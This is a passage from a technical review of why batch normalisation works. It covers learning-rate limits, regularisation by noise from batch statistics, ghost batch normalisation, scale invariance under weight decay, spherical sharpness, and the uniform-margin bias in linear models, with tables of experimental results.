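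A poor start to training explains much of the limit on the learning rate. After one epoch at 0.0001, the unnormalised network could continue at 0.01. Depth also matters. A 32-layer version without normalisation could train at 0.1 from the beginning. Placing one normalisation layer after the last residual block of the 110-layer network allowed a rate of 0.03 and gave 90.1% test accuracy, about two thirds of the full improvement. Dauphin and Cubuk later found that a single final normalisation layer gave a similar share of the improvement on ImageNet.

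Theoretical work connects the size of the signals to the largest usable rate. Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019), in *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, calculated that the layer lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes in its weights. The rate limits they predicted agreed with their experiments. Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs*, approximate the curvature for one layer of weights as the product of two factors, one depending on the layer's inputs X and the other on its gradients. The highest stable learning rate is then proportional to

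1 / λ_max(XᵀX)

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. If all the inputs to a layer double, this eigenvalue quadruples and the highest stable rate falls to a quarter, provided the gradients stay the same. In small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues found much lower eigenvalues with batch normalisation than without it, especially in the deeper layers.

Batch normalisation also widened the range of usable learning rates in a recent reinforcement learning experiment. In *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), agents without normalisation lost much of their performance on simulated movement tasks at higher learning rates, while agents with a variant of batch normalisation kept theirs. The paper attributes this to a smoother loss, but better-scaled signals could produce the same rewards.

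### Growing signals and lengthening paths

Bjorck and colleagues describe networks in which signals get larger from layer to layer, and Raghu and colleagues describe networks in which paths get longer. Batch normalisation stops the growth in both cases. Making every signal in a network ten times as large also makes every path through it ten times as long, so the two kinds of growth can be the same thing.

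Growth in a network's signals doesn't lengthen the path between two images if every image shares that growth. The unnormalised network that gave nearly every image the same class had a lot of this shared growth, although the variances of its signals grew too.

The timing also differs, since Raghu and colleagues measured trajectories that lengthened over many thousands of training steps, whereas the growth that Bjorck and colleagues describe was present at the start or appeared within one oversized step. At the low learning rate that worked, signals in the unnormalised network shrank during the first few batches, most of all in the higher layers. This fits Raghu and colleagues' 2016 finding that training shortens trajectories in networks that start with large weights. In Bjorck and colleagues' network, the growth that batch normalisation prevents mainly hinders training, and training at a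 low learning rate can remove some of it without normalisation.

### From larger steps to better generalisation

To find out whether the higher learning rate also explained the higher accuracy, Bjorck and colleagues trained the normalised network at 0.0001, the rate the unnormalised one needed. Its advantage in test accuracy disappeared. It also overfitted more than at 0.1, with a much larger gap between training and test accuracy. A rate of 0.003 gave results in between.

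Other normalisation methods mostly lost accuracy at low rates too. The table gives the network's test accuracy in per cent.

| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation | 93.1 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 84.5 |
| Instance normalisation | 92.8 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 81.4 |
| Layer normalisation | 85.4 | 91.7 | 89.5 | 85.1 |

None of these methods mixes information between examples, so the benefit of a high learning rate doesn't depend on noise from batch statistics. Layer normalisation did best at a rate of 0.01, which shows that a higher rate isn't always better.

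Bjorck and colleagues explain the link to accuracy through the noise in the training steps. Each step uses the average gradient over a batch of B examples instead of the whole training set. If C is the average squared difference between one example's gradient and the full gradient, the average squared error of a step is at most

η² · C / B

A higher learning rate η makes each step noisier. It also makes each step longer, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. The squared noise accumulated over that distance is then roughly proportional to η/B, where B is the batch size. On this estimate, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 has the same effect as making the batch a thousand times smaller. Bjorck and colleagues argue that the extra noise keeps training from settling in sharp minima and steers it towards wide ones, which generalise better.

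Experiments directly support the claim that noise leads training to flatter regions. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), full-batch training of a fully connected network with a sharpness limit of 2/η = 200 settled at a sharpness of 207.8, while training with batches of 50 settled at 190.8. The difference was larger in a convolutional network, at about 202 against 131. The link between flatness and test accuracy is weaker, as the 20-layer networks measured by Yao and colleagues show. Cohen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation.

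C also differs between networks. The unnormalised network had much larger gradients at the start, so its steps may have been noisier than its low learning rate suggests. But much of that gradient was common to all images, and only differences between images count as noise. We therefore can't tell from the learning rates alone which network trained with more noise.

The matched comparison is also limited, because 0.0001 is a very poor learning rate for the normalised network. It shows that batch normalisation loses its advantage when the network can't take larger steps, but not that it would have no advantage at a rate that suits both networks. In residual networks trained with small batches, De and Smith found that the best learning rates with and without normalisation were similar, and usually far below the highest stable rate. The normalised networks still had higher test accuracy, but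 they also had lower training loss, so better fitting may explain the difference. Galloway and colleagues trained an eight-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, using the same learning rate. The normalised network had slightly higher test accuracy, though it didn't fit the training data better.

Larger learning rates and well-scaled signals explain much of the gain in training speed, although normalised networks can also train faster at the same learning rate. Larger learning rates best explain the gains in test accuracy in very deep networks that can't take normal-sized steps without normalisation, but they don't explain the smaller gains at matched rates. Smoothness along the training path doesn't explain the gains in speed or accuracy very well, since sharpness ends up near the same limit with and without batch normalisation.

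### Smoothness in the weights and in the inputs

A loss that changes gently as the *weights* move is easier to minimise. The trajectory account needs something else, a network whose output changes gently as the *image* changes. For a layer with weights W and inputs h, if δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, then

gradient with respect to W = δhᵀ
gradient with respect to h = Wᵀδ

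The gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights W grows with the size of the layer's input h, and the gradient with respect to h grows with the size of W. Rescaling a ReLU network so that h doubles and W halves leaves the network's function unchanged, but doubles the gradient with respect to W and quadruples the corresponding second derivatives. Batch normalisation can therefore make the weights easier to train by controlling the size of h, without making the network less sensitive to its input images.

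Experiments have found that networks with batch normalisation are smoother with respect to their weights, tolerating larger weight changes during training. In most matched pairs, however, they are less smooth with respect to their inputs and are easier to fool with small changes to an image.

Theorem 4.1 appears to connect the two, because the gradient at a hidden layer determines the gradient at the image once the earlier layers are fixed. But its two subtractions come from recalculating the mean and variance for each batch. After training, the layer uses running statistics, which don't cancel shifts or stretches of a channel's values, so both subtractions disappear and only the stretch factor γ/σ remains.

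## Experiments on the noise from batch statistics

Recalculating the mean and variance for every batch makes training noisy. For example, the value 11 normalises to 0.2 in the batch 3, 9, 11, 17 but to −1.4 in the batch 11, 17, 19, 25. The network must learn to classify images despite such changes. *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020), a survey, reports a common belief that batch-normalised networks generalise better because of this noise.

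The noise shrinks as the batch grows. Kosson, Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Ghost Noise for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, calculate its size for a fully connected layer whose normalised values are independent and normally distributed. The mean of a batch of N examples varies around the true mean with variance 1/N, so the typical error is 0.5 standard deviations for a batch of 4, 0.18 for 32 and 0.03 for 1,024.

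In image networks, the noise depends on how much a channel's average differs between images. A batch of 32 images with 28 by 28 maps gives 25,088 values per channel. If these were all independent, the error in the batch mean would be only 0.006 of the channel's standard deviation. But values from one image tend to be high or low together. If differences between images account for a tenth of the channel's variance, the error is about 0.056, nine times as large.

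### The penalty on γ

Luo, Wang and colleagues work out the average effect of this noise in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*. For a single layer with batch normalisation and a ReLU, they find that the expected training loss is approximately

loss with population statistics + ζ · γ²

Population statistics are the mean and variance over the whole training set, so the first term contains no batch noise. The strength of the penalty is

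ζ = (ρ + 2)/(8M) · I(γ) + s/(2M)

Here M is the batch size, and ρ measures how heavy the tails of the channel's distribution are (0 for a normal distribution). I(γ) is the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to γ. The quantity s is the average of a sigmoid of the layer's signals, so it is close to 1 for a unit that is usually active and close to 0 for one usually off.

Both parts follow from the rule that adding noise of variance v to a quantity raises the average loss by about v/2 times the curvature of the loss in that quantity. Errors in the batch mean shift the layer's output with variance γ²/M, and the curvature in this model is s, which gives the second part. Errors in σ have the same effect as errors in γ of the same percentage, which have variance γ²(ρ + 2)/(4M). I(γ) stands in for the curvature with respect to γ, which gives the first part.

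Both parts of the penalty are inversely proportional to batch size. If s is 0.5 and γ is 1, the part from the mean adds 0.0078 to the loss with batches of 32 and 0.00024 with batches of 1,024. According to Luo and colleagues, this part penalises units with large outputs most, which discourages the network from relying on a few units. The part from σ penalises large gradients and correlated units.

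The formula is less reliable for deep networks. A smaller γ shrinks both the signal and the noise, so if later layers restore the scale, the ratio of noise to signal is unchanged. Penalising γ gives mixed results for a similar reason. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization*, applied weight decay to γ and β on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. Accuracy rose by 0.91 points in a ResNet-50 but fell by 0.13 points in an Inception network. They explain that almost every normalisation layer in Inception feeds into another one, which undoes the shrinkage, while the skip connections in a ResNet let some of the shrinkage reach the output.

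### Tests of the penalty

Luo and colleagues first tested the formula on one-layer networks with 4,096 inputs, which learned to copy the outputs of a fixed network from noisy examples. In theory, the error of an unregularised linear network on new data grows without limit as the number of training examples approaches the number of inputs. Batch normalisation with batches of 32 reduced this overfitting, and its error matched that of a network with an explicit penalty of γ²/(2M) and no batch statistics. A ReLU network trained with batches of 16 matched one with a penalty of γ²/(4M). These networks didn't subtract the batch mean, so the agreement supports only the part of the penalty that comes from σ. For the linear network, the best penalty was 16 times as strong as the one that batches of 32 provide.

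A ResNet-18 with batch normalisation overfitted more and was less accurate on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,024 than with batches of 128. Luo and colleagues then replaced the batch statistics with population statistics, estimated from 10,000 training examples, and added the γ² penalty. This network outperformed the batch-normalised ones. A fixed penalty can therefore replace the noise as a regulariser.

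They also placed batch normalisation in one layer at a time and varied the batch size. With larger batches, γ² and the validation loss (the loss on held-out data) both increased, as the formula predicts. But varying the batch size also changed how many examples were used for each gradient, so batch statistics may not explain the whole increase in loss.

In another experiment, they trained a network with batch normalisation until its weights had almost stopped changing, then folded γ/σ into the weights and continued training without batch statistics. The training loss fell, the validation loss rose, and the weights grew. Larger weights in a network without normalisation generally mean more stretching, so this suggests that batch normalisation had been limiting it. However, removing the layers also removed scale invariance, so the loss of noise may not be why the weights grew.

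### Smaller batches for normalisation only

To change the noise in the statistics without changing the gradient batch, researchers split each training batch into smaller groups and normalise each group separately, but still average the gradient over the whole batch. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) introduced this method as ghost batch normalisation. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent. The small batches contained 128 images, or 256 for the Wide ResNet, and the large ones contained 4,096. Hoffer and colleagues raised the learning rate for the large batches.

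| | Small batches | Large batches | Large batches, normalised in groups of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 89.3 | 90.5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 71.2 |

Normalising over smaller groups within each batch (ghost batch normalisation) recovered between a third and four fifths of the accuracy lost with large batches, but in three smaller networks it added at most 0.3 points. Training for as many steps as with small batches closed almost all of the remaining gap, which means much of the harm from large batches is unrelated to normalisation. Gradient noise has a separate effect. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that test accuracy still dropped with gradient batches above 2,048 when the networks used ghost batch normalisation and the same number of steps.

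Summers and Dinneen found that smaller groups can help at ordinary batch sizes too. With training batches of up to 128 images, the best group size raised accuracy by 5.8 points on Caltech-256 and 0.84 points on CIFAR-100. It made no difference on SVHN, where the network already reached 98.8% accuracy and hardly overfitted. This pattern is consistent with regularisation, which should help most where networks overfit most.

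The best group size seems to depend more on the task than on the gradient batch size. In *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), groups of 4 or 8 images worked best for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every gradient batch size tested. Groups of 16 to 64 worked best for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, Wu and Johnson (2021) fixed the gradient batch at 1,024 on ImageNet, varied the group size from 2 to 1,024, and got their best results with groups of 32 to 128.

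*Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks* (2021) provides some contrary evidence, reporting that batches of 100, 500 and 1,000 gave similar test performance. But the noise is already small at 100, and most of the gains in the other experiments came from smaller groups.

### Why very small batches hurt

Very small batches destroy information. In a fully connected layer with batches of two, the normalised values are −1 and 1 unless the two inputs are equal, so the batches (10, 11) and (10, 100) produce the same result. Summers and Dinneen show that with a batch of B examples, no normalised value can be larger than √(B − 1), which is 1.7 for a batch of four. After training, running statistics remove this limit because an example no longer contributes to the mean and variance used to normalise it. Later layers may then receive larger signals than any in training.

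Wu and Johnson measured how much of the harm comes from this mismatch. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The gradient batch was 256 or 1,024, depending on the experiment.

| Normalisation in training | Statistics used for testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 2 | Running statistics | 64.5 |
| Groups of 2 | Population statistics, recalculated after training | 68.0 |
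| Groups of 2 | Statistics of each test group of 2 | about 74.5 |
| Groups of 2, then fixed statistics for the last 20 of 100 epochs | The same fixed statistics | 74.8 |
| Groups of 32 | Population statistics, recalculated after training | 76.5 |

With groups of 2, only about two points of the 12-point loss remain when testing uses the same kind of statistics as training, so most of the loss comes from the change of statistics after training. Wu and Johnson attribute some of the harm to noise that makes the training data harder to fit. With larger groups, a slight mismatch between training and test statistics can help, and they count it as part of the regularising effect.

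Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Spooky Action at a Distance*, suggest that replacing batch statistics with population statistics can also remove useful information. They trained convolutional networks to output each position in a sequence of random numbers. Without normalisation, the networks failed in the middle of the sequence because no unit there could detect either end. Networks with normalisation learned to pass information along the sequence through the shared mean and variance, and with batch normalisation this worked for batches of four. Population statistics cannot carry this information. It is unclear whether image classifiers come to depend on information passed in this way.

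In *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026), the accuracy of a batch-normalised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 fell from 82.2% with batches of 512 to 67.9% with batches of 8 and 1.1%, about the same as guessing, with single images. Each gradient was also computed from fewer images, but a network without normalisation fell only from 83.3% to 80.7% and then to 76.2%, so most of the loss seems to come from batch normalisation. Batches of 8 were among the best in the 2018 experiments on CIFAR-100, so the point at which the noise becomes harmful depends on the network and how it is trained.

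### Noise without small batches

Kosson and colleagues separated the helpful noise from the harmful mismatch between training and testing. They normalised each example using the whole batch, then drew a random group of examples for it and used that group's mean and standard deviation to shift and rescale the result. The example rarely had much effect on its own group's statistics, so its signals in training were closer to those in testing. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with gradient batches of 256.

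| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch normalisation | 77.10 | 77.43 |
| Normalised in groups of 16 | 78.20 | 76.90 |
| Normalised in groups of 64 | not reported | 77.48 |
| Added noise from groups of 16 | 78.84 | 77.62 |
| Added noise from groups of 64 | not reported | 77.98 |

On ImageNet, normalising in small groups barely helped or did harm, but adding the noise alone raised accuracy by about half a point. On CIFAR-100, adding noise to only the mean or only the standard deviation improved accuracy, but by less than adding noise to both.

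The noise also helped networks that normally have none. Adding it to a ResNet-18 with layer normalisation raised validation accuracy on CIFAR-100 to about the level of ghost batch normalisation. Dropout and random noise drawn from the theoretical formula helped less than noise from real groups of examples. Kosson and colleagues suggest this is because real batch noise varies between channels, depending on how much each channel's values differ from image to image. If so, a single penalty strength for the whole network would miss part of the effect.

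### The prediction about batch size

Lowering γ also lowers the stretch factor γ/σ, so both the noise account and Raghu and colleagues' trajectory account predict that networks with batch normalisation stretch their inputs less. They differ over batch size. The trajectory account by itself gives no reason for accuracy to depend on how many examples are normalised together. For a given set of weights, σ over the whole training set is the same whether training normalises in groups of 16 or 1,024, so dividing by it shortens paths by the same amount.

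Accuracy depends on the size of the normalisation batch even when the gradient batch stays fixed, which favours the view that batch normalisation regularises through noise. But the effect is often modest. On ImageNet, Kosson and colleagues raised accuracy by only 0.05 points when they cut the normalisation batch from 256 to 64, which quadruples the variance of the noise. On the same dataset, Dauphin and Cubuk's feature penalty matched batch normalisation without any batch noise.

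Both accounts could be right. Noise might improve generalisation by lowering γ, which would shorten trajectories. If so, trajectory lengths at the output should grow with the size of the batch used for normalisation. Luo and colleagues found that γ² grows with this batch size, but γ in one layer doesn't determine the length of a trajectory through the whole network.

A penalty on γ² can also arise without batch noise. Annamalai and Thakur (2022), in *Theoretical Insight into Batch Normalization*, consider a single normalised linear unit with noise of variance τ² added to its inputs. If the clean inputs have variance λ in every direction, the noise raises the expected squared error by

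γ² · τ² / (λ + τ²)

This is the squared stretch factor times the variance of the noise, and it doesn't contain the batch size. A smaller γ makes the unit less sensitive to disturbances in its inputs, much as in the trajectory account. But the penalty appears only if the inputs are noisy. In their experiments on MNIST, Annamalai and Thakur measure the size of the weights, not test accuracy, so the results don't show that this effect improves generalisation.

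Nobody appears to have measured trajectory length in networks trained with different normalisation batch sizes. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested a batch-normalised ResNet-9 on noisy CIFAR-10 images. With 3% noise, accuracy was 29.8% for batches of 32, 30.2% for 64 and 29.1% for 128. These differences are well within the variation between results. With more noise, accuracy fell below 20% at every batch size, which is too close to guessing to be informative. If smaller batches made networks much less sensitive to their inputs, the results would probably show a clearer trend, although this range of batch sizes is narrow.

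The memorisation of wrong labels also counts against the simple explanation that batch normalisation regularises through noise. Doan and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained with 5% of its labels wrong memorised more of them with batch normalisation than without it, across the batch sizes they tried. If the noise limited memorisation at all, its effect was too weak to offset whatever else in batch normalisation makes memorising easier.

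## Theory of scale invariance, weight decay and flat minima

Because of scale invariance, the size of the weights before a normalisation layer has no effect on the network's output. During training, however, it influences how much each step changes the weights' direction. Several researchers have linked this to how well normalised networks generalise.

### Why the weights grow

Let w be the weights that feed one normalised channel and L the training loss. Leaving out the small constant ε, scale invariance means that L(cw) = L(w) for every positive number c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and then setting c = 1 gives

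w · ∇L(w) = 0

so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to w instead gives

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c

so doubling the weights halves the gradient. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η therefore moves the weights at right angles to themselves, and by Pythagoras' theorem

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η² ‖∇L(w)‖²

The norm of the weights grows at every step until the gradient reaches zero.

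Since only the direction of w affects the output, the natural measure of a step is the angle by which it turns the weights. Let g be the gradient at w/‖w‖, the point with the same direction and norm 1. The gradient at w is then g/‖w‖, and a small step turns the weights by about

(η/‖w‖²) · ‖g‖

The factor η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) derives it by assuming that the norm hardly changes within a step, and *Norm matters* (Hoffer, Banner and colleagues, 2018) obtains it without that assumption.

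Growing weights thus lower the effective learning rate, which protects training from a badly chosen η. Suppose w and the gradient both have norm 1 and η is 100. The first step raises ‖w‖² to 10,001, and the effective learning rate drops from 100 to about 0.01. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, prove that full-batch gradient descent approaches a point of zero gradient whatever fixed learning rate is used for the scale-invariant weights. After T steps, the smallest gradient so far is at most of order 1/√T, the same rate as with a well-tuned learning rate. The proof requires a smooth loss, which excludes ReLUs, and a suitable learning rate for the other parameters. It covers only training, and in their experiments the best test accuracy still required tuning, although a wider range of learning rates worked well.

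### The equilibrium under weight decay

In an unnormalised network, weight decay limits the functions the network can compute by keeping the weights small. It doesn't have this effect on weights that feed into a normalisation layer, because scaling them down leaves the function unchanged. Van Laarhoven concluded that the penalty has no direct regularising effect on these weights and acts only by changing the effective learning rate.

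With weight decay λ, the update is

w_new = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The two terms are still perpendicular, so

‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)² ‖w‖² + η² ‖∇L(w)‖²

Weight decay shrinks large weights by more in absolute terms, while the gradient enlarges them by less, so the norm tends towards a value where the two effects balance. Setting ‖w_new‖ = ‖w‖ and ignoring the tiny term (ηλ)² gives

η ‖∇L(w)‖ / ‖w‖ ≈ √(2ηλ)

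The left side is the angle of the turn in radians. With the common settings η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it is √0.0001 = 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree per step. With momentum α, which carries part of each step into the next, the angle is √(2ηλ/(1 + α)), which is about 0.007 radians for α = 0.9.

*Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) already gave √(2ηλ) as the effective learning rate. (Van Laarhoven's paper gives √(η/λ) for the equilibrium value of η/‖w‖², but its formulas lead to √(ηλ).) In *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that the norm settles long before training has nearly finished, provided the average of ‖g‖² changes slowly. Their measurements on ImageNet and on an object-detection dataset closely matched the predicted angles. An earlier explanation was that the norm settles because training has nearly finished, which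 can't be right if the weights are still turning at a constant rate.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so layers with very different gradients end up rotating at the same rate. According to *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), this is how weight decay balances learning across a network.

If successive turns are in unrelated directions, the cosine of the angle between the current and original weights is about (1 − ηλ)ⁿ after n steps. At the settings above, it falls to 0.37 after 1/(ηλ) = 20,000 steps. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) conjectures that the function a normalised network computes also settles in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), and suggests that this is the key to why batch normalisation works.

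### How much of the accuracy gain comes from step size

Weight decay considerably improves the test accuracy of normalised networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, trained the networks in the table on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent and without data augmentation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-32 |
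|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Weight decay only | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Batch normalisation only | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Both | 88.9 | 90.7 |

In the ResNet, batch normalisation added 0.7 points without weight decay and 4.0 points with it. In the VGG network, it added about 4 points either way. The regularising effect of batch normalisation can thus depend heavily on weight decay, which many comparisons leave fixed.

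To test whether weight decay helps by keeping the effective learning rate high, Zhang and colleagues trained a normalised ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the weights grew, which cut the first layer's effective learning rate tenfold within 50 epochs. They then trained without weight decay again, but after each epoch they rescaled each normalised layer's weights to the norm they had at the same epoch in a run with weight decay. This closed almost the entire gap in test accuracy. Adding weight decay to the final layer, which has no normalisation after it, closed the rest.

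Hoffer and colleagues got the same result in a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 by correcting the learning rate instead of the weights. They also replaced each tenfold cut in the learning rate with a √10-fold increase in the norm, and accuracy again followed the original run. Together these experiments are strong evidence that weight decay helps normalised layers by keeping the steps large, but they don't show why larger steps improve generalisation.

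### Consequences for the trajectory account

In a seven-layer ReLU network without normalisation or biases, making every weight 10% larger roughly doubles the length of paths at the output. If normalisation follows every layer except the last, the same change makes them only 10% longer. Raghu and colleagues' claim that batch normalisation prevents lengthening is therefore true by construction for the part of the lengthening that comes from the size of the weights.

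In a plain chain of layers with ReLUs, the cancellation extends to γ and β. Arora and colleagues point out that multiplying both by the same constant in a hidden layer has no effect if another normalisation layer follows. Growth in scale can then affect the output only through the last normalisation layer and the final weights. Changes in the weights' direction can still make the network stretch its inputs more, and the cancellation does not limit this.

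Weight decay shortens trajectories directly in networks without normalisation, by shrinking the weights. In normalised networks it makes the steps larger, so it can shorten trajectories only if larger steps lead training to less sensitive functions.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' results is more favourable to the trajectory account. They also used K-FAC, an optimiser that adjusts each step using an estimate of the loss's curvature. For one version, they show that weight decay in a linear network amounts to a penalty on the squared norm of the input-output Jacobian. In nonlinear networks, weight decay with this optimiser substantially reduced the Jacobian norm. On CIFAR-10, it also raised accuracy from 83.9% to 89.8% for an unnormalised VGG-16 and from 85.2% to 90.6% for an unnormalised ResNet-32. With batch normalisation, the two networks reached 89.8% and 90.9% under the same optimiser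 and weight decay.

So networks that training had made less sensitive hardly needed batch normalisation. The experiment doesn't isolate sensitivity, though, because weight decay also helps K-FAC in another way. K-FAC adds a constant to its curvature estimate for stability, and if the weights grow large, this constant dominates the estimate and the optimiser behaves like ordinary gradient descent.

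### How weight decay can lead to flatter minima

In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) offer a reason why large steps might help. They argue that gradient descent with weight decay keeps moving a normalised network towards flatter minima, even after the network has fitted its training data.

Ordinary sharpness is a poor measure here because it depends on the norm of the weights. Lyu and colleagues instead measure sharpness after scaling the weights to norm 1, and call the result spherical sharpness:

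spherical sharpness = ‖w‖² · ordinary sharpness

Near a minimum the gradient is small, so weight decay shrinks the weights. This raises the effective learning rate until it reaches the stability limit, about 2 divided by the spherical sharpness. The weights then start to oscillate.

A simplified valley shows what the oscillation does. Let s be the position along the valley floor, h the distance from the floor, and

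loss = ½ · a(s) · h²

where a(s) is the sharpness at s. At the limit the effective learning rate is 2/a, and each step takes the weights from h to −h, straight across the valley. The slope of the loss along the floor is ½a′(s)h². Its sign is the same on both sides of the valley, so the sideways jumps cancel but the movements along the floor add up. Each step moves the weights towards smaller a by

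(2/a) · ½a′h² = h² · a′/a

The jump from h to −h is a turn of 2h, which is about √(2ηλ) at equilibrium. So h² is about ηλ/2, and the movement per step is (ηλ/2) · a′/a. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and a′/a = 1, sharpness takes about 40,000 steps to fall by a factor of 2.7.

The theorem proves a version of this for general losses and gives the same speed where sharpness changes gently along the floor. It assumes that

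- the loss is smooth and scale-invariant in all the parameters together
- training uses full-batch gradient descent with a very small ηλ
- the weights start close to a continuous set of minima, with a slight random displacement
- at each of these minima, one direction is sharper than all the others.

The effect requires steps of finite size. If the steps were infinitely small, the weights would not oscillate, and weight decay would change only the speed of training.

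In one case, flatter minima provably mean less stretching. Lyu and colleagues analyse linear regression with batch normalisation and more input dimensions than training examples, so many linear functions fit the data exactly. The flattest minimum is the one whose overall weights, after normalisation, have the smallest norm. For a linear function with one output, that norm is the Lipschitz constant, so training ends at the exact fit with the lowest worst-case sensitivity. But weight decay favours the same function in a model without batch normalisation.

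### Experiments on sharpness reduction

Lyu and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and no data augmentation. They made some networks fully scale-invariant. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first when the network had just fitted all its training data and then after much longer training.

| | On fitting the training data | Later |
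|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant VGG-11 | 69.1 | 84.3 |
| Scale-invariant ResNet-20 | 60.8 | 77.4 |
| Standard ResNet-20 | 67.5 | 80.4 |
| VGG-11 without weight decay | not reported | 66.4 |
| VGG-11 without batch normalisation | 56.8 | 56.3 |

In the three networks with batch normalisation and weight decay, spherical sharpness fell over the long run while accuracy rose. Without weight decay, sharpness and accuracy both stopped changing. On a training set of 2,000 images, stronger weight decay made sharpness fall faster and raised accuracy from 48.9% with none to 55.1% at λ = 0.0005.

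The timing fits the theory less well. The scale-invariant VGG-11 fitted its training data after about 680 steps. Over the next 47,000 or so steps, sharpness fell steadily, but accuracy rose only from 69.1% to 72.0%. The training loss then shot up and recovered, and the other 12 points of the accuracy gain followed. The theory doesn't cover such large spikes, and Lyu and colleagues say that they don't always reduce sharpness. The networks also reached the stability limit at the start of training, long before they were near a minimum, whereas the theorem assumes a start near one.

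### Does flatness predict generalisation?

*On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) gives several reasons to doubt that flatter minima generalise better. In an unnormalised VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 5,000, larger learning rates lowered sharpness but, beyond some point, didn't improve test accuracy. With large batches, an optimiser designed to find flat minima also lowered sharpness without improving accuracy.

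They then trained VGG-11 networks with and without batch normalisation to 99% training accuracy. At most learning rates, the two had nearly the same sharpness but clearly different test accuracy. The normalised network was more accurate at large learning rates and less accurate at small ones. If batch normalisation helped by reducing sharpness, the more accurate network should have been flatter.

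This comparison used ordinary sharpness, which full-batch training holds near 2/η for any network. With η = 0.1, that is 20. If the norm of a normalised network's weights falls from 10 to 5 while its ordinary sharpness stays at 20, its spherical sharpness falls from 2,000 to 500. Equal ordinary sharpness therefore doesn't rule out the reduction in spherical sharpness that Lyu and colleagues describe.

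However, spherical sharpness has no meaning in a network without normalisation, so we can use it only to compare normalised networks with one another, not to show that batch normalisation leads to flatter minima than training without it. Kaur and colleagues' results for unnormalised networks still count against a general rule that flatness improves accuracy.

The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict with a newer result. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, found that stronger weight decay led normalised networks to sharper minima and caused spikes in the training loss. They measured ordinary sharpness, which rises as the weights shrink even if spherical sharpness stays the same. For each scale-invariant layer they derive a critical norm

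c = √(ηρ/2)

where ρ is that layer's spherical sharpness. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 500, the critical norm is 5, and training becomes unstable if the weights shrink below it. Loss spikes became more pronounced with stronger weight decay in a ResNet-50 and a 187-million-parameter transformer. In small networks on MNIST they appeared with normalisation but not without it.

According to Amin, the equilibrium can be unstable. In a simple regression model with a constant learning rate, small deviations from equilibrium grow by a factor of √(1 + ηλ(1 − ηλ)) per step. At the usual settings this factor is only 1.000025, so a deviation takes about 28,000 steps to double. The angle then fluctuates around a long-run average of √(2ηλ). The instability disappears in this model if the learning rate falls fast enough, as it does late in many training schedules.

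### Uniform margins in linear models

Even without weight decay, batch normalisation can change which solution training reaches. *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that gradient descent on a linear model with batch normalisation converges to a classifier with the same margin (output times label) on every training example. Without normalisation, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example.

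For given γ and β, the layer fixes the average squared output, so a larger margin on one example leaves less for the others. Enlarging a margin that is already large reduces the loss only slightly, so the loss is lowest when all the margins are equal. The convergence error shrinks like exp(−c · log² t) after t steps, for some positive constant c, which is faster than any fixed power of 1/t.

The two kinds of classifier can stretch their inputs by very different amounts. Suppose one example is at (1, 0) with label 1, another is at (−3, −1) with label −1, and the boundaries pass through the origin. Each classifier in the table is scaled so that its smallest margin is 1.

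| | Maximum margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| Outputs for the two examples | 1 and −3 | 1 and −1 |
| Length of the output path between the examples | 4 | 2 |
| Largest stretch in any direction | 1 | 2.24 |
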